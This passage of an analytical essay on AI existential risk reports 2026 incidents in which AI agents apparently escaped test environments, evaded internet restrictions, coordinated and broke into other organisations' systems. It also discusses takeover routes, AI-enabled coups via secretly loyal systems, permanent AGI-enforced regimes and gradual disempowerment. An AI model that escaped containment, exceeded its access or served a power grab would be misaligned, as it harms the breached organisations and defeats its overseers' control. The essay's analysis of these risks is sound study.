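Other developers soon disclosed similar breaches. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic announced within days that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the earliest took place in April, months before the public heard of them. It also reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had found ways around another company's security. The known damage was again to computers and data, which their owners could secure or replace.

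### Near misses, warnings or neither

Sienicki and Sienicki break the route from an AI failure to an existential catastrophe into steps. The failure has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. The July intrusion had real effects, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had also entered other companies' systems. But the effects did not spread much further, and intervention worked.

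The July intrusion was therefore not a near miss for humanity. When Petrov dismissed his alarm in 1983, missiles that could kill hundreds of millions of people were ready to fire. OpenAI's agents had nothing comparable, and no current system is known to have the abilities needed to cause extinction.

It may have been a near miss for a smaller disaster. Many companies and researchers download models from Hugging Face, so an agent that had secretly altered popular ones could have caused damage in thousands of places at once. There is no evidence that any agent tried. Still, relying on agents not to try is a weaker safeguard than a barrier that would have stopped them.

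The incidents were more useful as warnings, but OpenAI was slow to act on the early ones. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios reported that the company missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore cannot establish why OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signs, and the account of those weeks comes mainly from OpenAI.

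OpenAI responded to the breach by strengthening its controls and pausing some training. It described the incident as a failure of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as well as of security. These measures did not prevent another OpenAI agent from getting around the restrictions on its internet access during a training run on 20 September, the Press Trust of India reported. This time OpenAI stopped the run. The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. TVW reported in November that developers could choose whether to let intelligence agencies screen new models before release.

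These events do little to settle whether humanity gets only one try. People who expect to learn from small failures predicted failures that could be corrected. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict such failures, as long as AI systems are too weak to take over, so correctable failures are about equally likely on either view. The two months of missed warnings are more informative, because learning from a failure requires someone to notice it and act on it. It would be even more useful to know whether corrections that work on one generation of models also work on the next, more capable one.

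How quickly people respond also matters. OpenAI found out about stolen credentials after a week, which was soon enough. If an AI system could copy itself to other computers and the number of copies doubled daily, there would be 128 times as many after a week. The spread, like a leak of mirror bacteria, would be much easier to stop on the first day than on the seventh.

Some observers discount the incidents because people had disabled some of the models' guardrails. That is a fair reason not to expect the same behaviour from commercial products, but it is less reassuring about the tests. Developers need to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do, and during that time they rely on the test environment to contain it.

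### The chance of catastrophe and the chance that it is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the prevention of a catastrophe separately from recovery after one. For routes that pass through a catastrophe, the risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent, given catastrophe).

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe has a 20% chance of being permanent. The existential risk is 10% × 20% = 2%. Now suppose new safeguards halve the chance of catastrophe but mostly stop the recoverable ones, so that 30% of the remaining catastrophes would be permanent. The existential risk falls to 5% × 30% = 1.5%, even though each remaining catastrophe is more likely to be permanent.

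In this example, the safeguards prevent more than half of the recoverable catastrophes but only a quarter of the permanent ones. This could happen if monitoring caught clumsy AI agents and ordinary criminals but missed a capable system that hid what it was doing. The table adds two more cases. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Measures taken | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that it is permanent | Existential risk | Risk of a recoverable catastrophe |
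|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| Safeguards that stop mostly recoverable catastrophes | 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Safeguards that stop only recoverable catastrophes | 5% | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| Better preparation for recovery | 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

Halving the number of catastrophes reduces existential risk only if the chance that each one is permanent less than doubles. In this example, preparing for recovery reduces existential risk the most, but it leaves a 9% chance of a catastrophe that might kill millions of people. Prevention and recovery measures are also hard to separate in practice, because the same institutions may be responsible for both, as Sienicki and Sienicki note.

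Many published estimates cover only the first factor. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that did that much damage but killed nobody would qualify, even though the world would recover from it.

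The same is true of a September 2026 warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. As the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* explains, this could do billions of dollars of damage and disrupt power, water and transport without ending humanity. Some experts think even this is far-fetched, because the internet has so many separate parts.

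Other figures combine both factors. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by AI Impacts sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". In the survey it published in January 2024, AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Some of that probability therefore covers outcomes in which people survive.

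*We made a map of the Doom Debate*, from a 2026 project led by Sean Herrington, applies the same two factors to many separate scenarios: the chance that each happens and the chance that it then ends in doom. A scenario with a 30% chance of happening and a 5% chance of doom would add 1.5 percentage points to the total chance of doom, while one with a 5% chance of happening and a 50% chance of doom would add 2.5. The scenarios must not overlap, or the total would count some futures twice.

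### The search for complete routes

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases. The researchers could not describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out either. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that aim, have access to the machinery that could do it, be able to deceive or persuade people, and be able to keep running without human maintenance.

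They concluded that strict safeguards in nuclear command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, they warned that this could change if countries made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. Even then, a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. They thought AI might transform the design of new pathogens, but the attack they described still depended on people to oversee and carry it out.

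A 2026 review of AI catastrophe scenarios checked 3,184 documents and found 58 that described at least one complete path to extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent dystopia, according to RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language news report. The reviewers sorted the 95 scenarios in these documents into eight categories. The review appears to be part of Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute's *Solving the Right Problem*, a project to catalogue the ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe and identify where researchers disagree.

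The categories form three groups. In the first, AI takes control of the future, whether through one system, several systems or a gradual transfer of authority. In the second, AI helps a few people gain power over everyone else. In the third, AI makes people more capable of destruction, through dangerous inventions or automated warfare. RBC-Ukraine reports 60, 1 and 3 scenarios in these groups, which add up to only 64, so its breakdown must be incomplete or wrong.

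The reviewers stressed that the number of scenarios in a category does not measure its probability. The number mostly reflects what researchers have chosen to write about, and several scenarios may be versions of the same idea. The 58 works are also not 58 independent pieces of evidence. Some of this literature is meant to persuade. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes scenarios in which all or almost all people die, and is partly intended to win public support for preventing them.

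### Whether the scenarios have a mechanism

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the arguments for AI doom "just don't really hold water". He compared them to science fiction and suggested that AI companies find them useful for recruiting. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He worries more that a few organisations will control AI, and through it the information everyone receives.

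The sceptics' best argument is that nobody has demonstrated how AI would kill everyone. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* cites a contributor to *MIT Technology Review* who sees no realistic pathway with present-day AI. Some people who worry about the risk admit the difficulty, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety and wrote that specific scenarios are very hard to convey. Discussions of AI risk often lack such pathways, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to map them step by step.

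Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can predict an outcome without knowing the details. For example, a beginner will lose to a strong chess program, although nobody can say which moves will beat him. The comparison is only partly convincing. Humanity would start with nearly all the resources, while chess players start with equal forces. Chess programs have also beaten a great many people already, and no AI system has a record of defeating humanity.

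Cappelen and colleagues reply that any story in which humanity survives for thousands of years alongside extremely powerful AI is speculative, just as critics say stories of destruction are. They argue that anyone who expects survival should therefore explain which safeguard will work. This is reasonable if extremely powerful systems are likely, which is also disputed.

Sienicki and Sienicki side with neither camp. They insist that each step towards a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole route. If a route has six steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of completing the route is 1.6%. But if there are ten such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 15%. The routes are unlikely to be fully independent, since an effective way to shut down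 dangerous systems would block many of them at once.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened the sceptics' case on the early steps. AI agents escaped from test environments, coordinated with each other and broke into other companies, all of which had seemed much more speculative a few years earlier. The incidents provide almost no evidence about the last steps, in which an AI system would have to overcome organised human resistance and prevent any recovery. Sceptics are probably right that today's systems could not do this, but Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about systems that do not exist yet.

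## Path dependence and regimes that advanced AI could make permanent

A dictator who kept control of advanced AI systems could use them to stop anyone who opposed him, perhaps for as long as people exist. This danger is separate from that of an AI system escaping human control, which would have to overcome everyone who tried to stop it. No tyranny has been permanent so far, so the argument that AI could make one permanent rests on theory. Part of that theory comes from economists, who have studied since the 1980s why some arrangements persist after the reasons for them are gone.

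### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the standard English keyboard layout to a defect in early typewriters. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began developing a typewriter in 1867. Its metal letter arms jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. Mechanics at Remington, the firearms maker that took over production in 1873, finished the layout, putting every letter of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type the brand name quickly.

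At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs had found other ways to prevent jams. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer the QWERTY layout too. David attributes this to touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which teachers first taught on Remington's keyboard. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy it, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. Switching costs also favored QWERTY. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply, so manufacturers changed their keyboards to suit the typists.

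Arthur (1989) modelled this kind of competition in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Puffert's *Path Dependence* sets out a simple version with two technologies, A and B. Each customer gets a benefit of 10 from the technology she prefers and 8 from the other. Either benefit rises by about 0.1 for every earlier customer who chose that technology. At first everyone picks her favourite. Once A leads by more than 20 customers, even people who prefer B do better with A, so B never gains another customer. If the two kinds of customer are equally common and arrive at random, chance decides which technology wins, and this takes 441 customers on average.

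People can also end up adopting the worse technology. Suppose technology A gives each user a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier user of A, while B gives 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier user of B. The first customer chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After 90 people have chosen A, the next customer gets a benefit of 19 from it, but she would have got 31 from B if those 90 had chosen B instead. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse such an outcome.

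### The Pólya urn

David compared the choice of a keyboard to a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of another red is two-thirds. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. This pattern continues, so after ten draws every number of reds from zero to ten is equally likely. In the long run the share of red settles at a value that could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

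If eight of the first ten draws are red, the urn holds nine red balls and three blue, and red's share is 75%. The next draw raises the share to 10/13 with probability 3/4, or lowers it to 9/13 with probability 1/4. The average of these is

3/4 × 10/13 + 1/4 × 9/13 = 3/4.

Every later draw also leaves the average unchanged, so the expected final share of red is 75%. The actual final share has a 90% chance of falling between 53% and 92%, and blue has a 3% chance of ending up with the majority.

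Early draws matter most. The first draw moves red's expected final share from 50% to either 67% or 33%. If the urn holds 501 balls of each colour after 1,000 draws, the next draw moves that expected share by only 0.05 percentage points. The process is non-ergodic because red's average share across many urns is 50%, while each urn settles on its own share.

Each colour will always come up again in this urn. David had in mind a version with stronger increasing returns, in which one colour's share approaches 100%. For example, the chance of drawing each colour might be proportional to the square of its number. With nine reds and three blues, the chance of red would then be 81/(81 + 9), or 90%. In this version, every new ball after some draw has the same colour. The finite-sum condition for survival explains the difference. Once red is far enough ahead, the chances of drawing blue shrink so fast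 that they add up to a finite total, whereas in the simple urn the total is infinite. An observer could not identify the last blue draw when it happened, because another would still be possible.

### Costly to leave or impossible to leave

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think harmful lock-ins are much rarer than David and Arthur suggest. As Puffert explains, they argue that people can often foresee a better outcome and profit by bringing it about. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned technology B could sell it below cost until it had enough users, then raise the price. If nobody finds a change worthwhile, the old arrangement may be the best available once we count the cost of changing it.

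Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the evidence about keyboards. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to a layout patented by August Dvorak and a colleague became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found those experiments dubious and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 6% or less. Puffert replies that early buyers often cannot know which technology will turn out better. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never showed that rival manufacturers offered typing lessons when touch typing was spreading. Their criticism is therefore more convincing about the small size of QWERTY's disadvantage than about how it became the standard.

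Even if QWERTY is inferior, people can abandon it. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes on the debate, switching is worthwhile when the present value of the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose switching costs $1,000 and the interest rate is 5%. Saving $40 a year forever is worth $800 today, so people shouldn't switch, but saving $60 a year is worth $1,200, so they should. Railways in the American South also switched standards in 1886, changing the gauge of about 11,500 miles of track in two days to match the lines further north.

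Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy for a bad lock-in requires people who would gain from a change to be free to pursue it. The maker of a better keyboard can advertise it, but a political regime's defenders may imprison the leader of a banned opposition party. A regime that could stop all attempts to replace it would be impossible to replace, however much people would gain from the change.

### How past regimes ended

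Dictatorships have ended in several ways, and advanced AI might affect all of them.

| Exit | Example | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 | Rulers might live much longer, or leave AI systems to carry on their policies |
| Revolt | Security forces in Leipzig did not fire on a huge crowd in October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later | Surveillance could find organisers early, and machines would not refuse to shoot |
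| Split in the elite | Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | Rulers might need far fewer officers and officials |
| Military defeat | Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979 | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Outside competition | The Soviet Union fell behind the West and broke up in 1991 | A world government would have no rivals to fall behind |

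Revolts and elite splits succeed largely because rulers need other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. These people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so rulers cannot antagonise them too much. Automated police and soldiers would remove this limit.

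Blocking most of the ways a regime can end would only delay its fall, because a regime that faces a steady chance of ending each year will eventually end. If each of the five ways had a 1% chance of ending the regime in any given year, it would last about 20 years on average. If AI eliminated four of them, the average would rise to 100 years.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a totalitarian regime could last. He noted that the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died, and that comparison with freer and richer countries abroad undermined both. A totalitarian world government would have no other countries to be compared with. He guessed there was a 5% chance that one would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

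### Taking power with AI

Someone who wants to seize a country today needs many accomplices, and any of them might refuse or talk. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The developers of military AI could give it secret loyalties. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the coup, design weapons and break into their opponents' computers.

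People who used AI to stage a coup would take a large risk themselves. A contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that they would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the coup, because they could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. An AI system with goals of its own could then take power for itself. The coup might therefore fail and still leave everyone else no freer than if it had succeeded. A successful coup would at least be evidence that people can make powerful AI systems obey them.

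### Keeping it forever

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could allow an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. William MacAskill summarises how this could work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. It designs all military and police machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that would not. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. Because the working systems will change as they learn, the regime periodically reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same.

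Copying gives the regime far more protection against forgetting or reinterpreting its purpose than any human institution has had. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of damage between inspections, and that the regime restores whichever version most copies agree on. If damage to each copy is independent, the chance that most copies are damaged is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine.

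MacAskill describes other ways a regime could become permanent. If Stalin could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the army, the police and the government with copies of it. Rulers might also be able to choose the preferences of new AI systems, and eventually those of children. Their subjects would then support them sincerely, so the regime would hardly need surveillance or force. Even without a dictator, people who could edit their own minds might make themselves incapable of doubting a religion or a political party.

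The sources of disruption might also run out. New inventions have upset many regimes, but a society that had made every important discovery would face no more disruption from new ones. A world government would have no competitors. If several powers existed and each could easily defend its territory, none could conquer another, and their initial division of land or distant star systems might last indefinitely.

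A regime would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Whether the regime lasts forever depends on how the chance of failure changes from one stage to the next. If it is 10% in the first stage and halves each time, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If it stays at 10%, the regime is certain to fall eventually, but has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years.

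MacAskill finds lock-in hard to define. If it means a situation that nobody can leave, it excludes a dictator who could give up power but never will, which is one of the cases that worry MacAskill most. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. By this definition, lock-in could occur when one country becomes dominant, even if its government later changes a great deal, or when an orderly world federation forms.

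MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is his personal judgement, not the result of a model. He uses it to argue against the view that anything we do, short of preventing extinction, will "wash out" over time. His mechanisms are a good answer to the claim that lasting influence is impossible, but they are weaker support for a number as large as a third because each depends on technology that does not yet exist.

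### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to permanent disempowerment in which nobody seizes power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems could not function without them. Wages have made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

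AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that insisted on human workers and managers would lose business to one that used faster, cheaper AI systems. A government that kept people in charge of its army and administration might fall behind its rivals. As wages shrank, people would have less to spend, and governments would depend more on taxing AI profits. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, so people would have less influence over culture.

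Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil-funded states, which can often ignore their citizens because they do not rely on taxing them. The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it has continued to tax its citizens heavily.

People might grow richer throughout this process. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of it fell from all to a tenth, they would have twice as much as before but control only a tenth of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford the necessities of life.

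The loss could be irreversible because there would be no dictator whose death might end it, and people would have given up the means of reversing it. A strike achieves nothing if employers do not need the strikers, and a protest achieves little if the police are machines that can predict it. People also could not count on one part of society to correct another. They might ask the government to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence the government and public opinion.

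Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating damage, describe a society sliding towards disaster almost without opposition, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and their expectations can change events. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and that the path of AI may therefore branch, stop or reverse.

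This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that competition would make resistance hard to coordinate. Both sides underemphasise timing. Workers and soldiers have great influence while employers and governments still need them, and might have almost none twenty years later. Early conflict could therefore prevent disempowerment, or speed it up if frightened governments responded by automating their police.

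### How permanence could fail

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

A regime that relied on AGI to enforce its constitution could fail for technical reasons. It would have to give the AGI the intended goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares think developers cannot do reliably. Copying the AGI would protect it against random damage, but every copy would contain any mistake its developers had made about its goals. Such a mistake might lead to a loss of control to AI instead of a permanent dictatorship.

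Rival states could also bring the regime down. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could change this, because a country with a small lead might quickly become too powerful for any rival to challenge. Rival governments could also sign treaties and have AGI enforce them. Competition among states makes a single world dictatorship less likely, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to help push people out of government.

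Values might drift even if the regime kept perfect copies of its original AGI. MacAskill compares consulting the original to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But after a few thousand years, most disputes would concern things the original had never encountered. Its answers would depend on how someone explained the new situation to it, so whoever explained it would have some power to change the outcome. A regime could avoid this by forbidding all change, but it would then be less able to respond to new threats.

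All these arguments concern a future much more distant than anyone has been able to predict. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future, since a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows that a turbulent process can settle, but we know that roulette balls do because we have watched many of them. We have only one human history to observe, and it is still going on.

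A regime's own calculation that it was secure would also be poor evidence, because it might contain a mistake, just as the safety arguments about colliders might. These objections are stronger against the claim that a regime could last forever than against the claim that one could last a thousand years, and a thousand-year regime would still be terrible.

### Whether a good order should be permanent

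The same methods could preserve a good society. An order that reliably prevented both extinction and tyranny would be an absorbing state that most people would be glad to enter. It could still allow change, like a closed set of states in a Markov chain, which the system can move around in but never leave. A constitution could let people change their laws, leaders and customs as often as they liked, and permanently forbid only a few things, such as one group taking power for good.

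The difficulty is deciding what to forbid. The US Constitution allowed later generations to amend most of it, but ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. If the framers could have made that protection permanent and left an AGI to enforce it, they might have done so, and many of them would have thought the result a good order.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a truly good future is a narrow target, and that even a world of abundance could contain a moral catastrophe. If this is right, a society that made its values permanent would probably make some serious errors permanent too, and its members might never discover them. If the regime had designed its people to approve of it, their approval would not be evidence that it was good, and a regime that covered the whole world would have no outsiders to point out its errors.

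Refusing to make anything permanent is also dangerous, because a less scrupulous group might later make its own regime permanent. MacAskill notes that someone who cares about liberal democracy could think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist takeover. The case for permanence is therefore strongest for rules that protect people's ability to criticise and change the political order. But people would have to interpret even those rules, and they could be wrong. If nobody could ever overrule them, their mistakes could not be corrected, which is the same defect as in the regimes the rules were meant to prevent.

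## Whether faster development makes catastrophe more likely

The claim that reckless development makes catastrophe predictable can mean that a catastrophe is almost certain to happen eventually, or that someone could say beforehand what it will be or when it will come. Either can be true without the other. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, one is certain in the long run and takes a century on average. But nobody could predict the date, because there is a 10% chance that it comes within 11 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 230. The physicists of 1942, by contrast, described a particular catastrophe in detail, and it turned out to be impossible.

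Faster development could shorten the time a society spends in danger, but it may also cause the society to make more mistakes and leave it less time to notice them.

### Two kinds of risk at two speeds

If a dangerous stage of technology carries a state risk of 0.5% a year and takes 100 years to cross, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving it. If development went twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would rise to 78%.

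Suppose the only danger comes from introducing ten new technologies, each with a 2% risk of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 82%, whether their introduction takes a century or a decade. If haste left less time for testing and doubled each risk to 4%, the chance of survival would fall to 66%.

Real societies face both kinds of risk. The table combines the ten transitions with a dangerous stage that lasts 100 years at the slow pace and 50 at the fast one.

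| State risk | Slow | Fast, with equal care | Fast, with doubled transition risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 50% survive | 64% | 52% |
| 0.1% a year | 74% survive | 78% | 63% |

If the state risk is 0.5% a year, even careless haste is slightly safer than going slowly, because it halves the time exposed to that large risk, but at 0.1% a year it is clearly worse. All the figures in the table depend on the assumption that the dangerous stage ends in safety, which is the most disputed assumption in this debate.

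### The case for speed

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner made a general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They write the chance of surviving forever as

S = exp(−∫ δ dt),

where δ is the hazard rate. This is the continuous form of the survival formula for separate periods. They then assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and add up the risk over levels of technology instead of years:

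∫ δ dt = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)^(−1) dA.

Each level of technology adds to the cumulative risk by its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends at that level, and faster progress shortens that time. Doubling the speed at every level halves the cumulative risk, which is why the chance of survival rose from 61% to 78% in the first example.

The argument holds even if the next few levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one, because society has to pass through them anyway to reach safety. Stopping development is the worst choice in this model because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever, which makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

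None of this explains why advanced technology would ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption for safety, by spending money or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is then proportional to A^α × x^β, where x is the share of possible consumption that people actually get.

In the paper's main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their consumption at the old level and put the whole gain into safety, x falls to a half and the hazard rate becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was.

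A government that wants the best outcome sacrifices no consumption for safety while people are poor. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the government gives up a growing share of consumption to make them safer. The hazard rate rises and then falls. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar one for pollution.

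Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure by risk aversion. In this model humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if risk aversion is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with common estimates.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when war between two nuclear powers first became possible. The annual risk of catastrophe reaches about 0.1% by 2024, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049, and then declines. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is modest because the leap removes only ten years of risk at roughly 0.1% a year. The simulated government spends nothing on safety before the peak, which they acknowledge is an unappealing feature of the model.

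### When safety keeps to the calendar

The argument for faster development applies only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves show that the outcome can be very bad when some of these things speed up more than others.

Suppose safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Laws take years to pass, for example, and inspectors learn from experience. Let the level of technology after t years be (1 + t)^k, and let safety measures multiply the risk by (1 + t)^(−2). The hazard rate is then proportional to (1 + t)^(k−2). The cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1, but infinite if k is above 1, which makes catastrophe certain.

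The table compares k = 0.5 with k = 1.5, assuming a hazard rate of 5% a year at the start.

| Time elapsed | Chance of survival, slow technology | Chance of survival, fast technology |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 91% | 40% |
| 1,000 years | 91% | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 91% | 0.005% |
| Forever | 90% | 0% |

The hazard rate falls every year in both columns. When technology develops fast, it falls too slowly, because the danger grows almost as quickly as safety improves.

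Speeding up AI alone looks more like this case than like a balanced acceleration. It would also speed up some safety work, such as the automated search for software flaws, but probably not treaties, courts or public understanding. The dispute about speed is therefore largely about how much of safety can be accelerated.

Transition risk also weakens the case for speed. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Without a government response, faster development reduces the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and increases it if ζ is above 1. In the earlier example, doubling the speed doubled the risk of each transition, which corresponds to a ζ of 2.

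If a government responds well, faster development can be safer over a wider range of parameter values. But this result depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, works however many laboratories are running experiments, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe their study of transition risk as limited and expect other plausible models to give different answers.

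### Doubts about the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. He points out that people think the present is dangerous because technology has become so powerful, and that future technology will be more powerful still. Something else would have to make the future safe, and he is not convinced by the usual suggestions for what that could be.

The risk of catastrophe might fall if humanity grows wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But a country with 5% of the world's people already bears 5% of the harm from a global catastrophe, so uniting it with the rest of the world would make the catastrophe at most twenty times as important to its government. Thorstad thinks a much larger change is necessary. The risk might also fall if people settle other planets. This would protect humanity against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligent AI or an engineered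 plague could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad takes the economic argument more seriously. His objections are to an early version by Aschenbrenner alone. In that version danger came from consumption, but the most feared risks come from technology itself. The later model fixes this by letting technology raise the hazard rate directly, but it does not resolve his objection that governments will choose badly. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country pays for too little of it and hopes that others will pay more. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the earth could deflect one towards it.

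The length of the dangerous period matters as much as its existence. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. Thorstad's calculation assumes that the risk drops to 0.1% a century after the dangerous period and that every century is equally valuable. Under those assumptions, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty.

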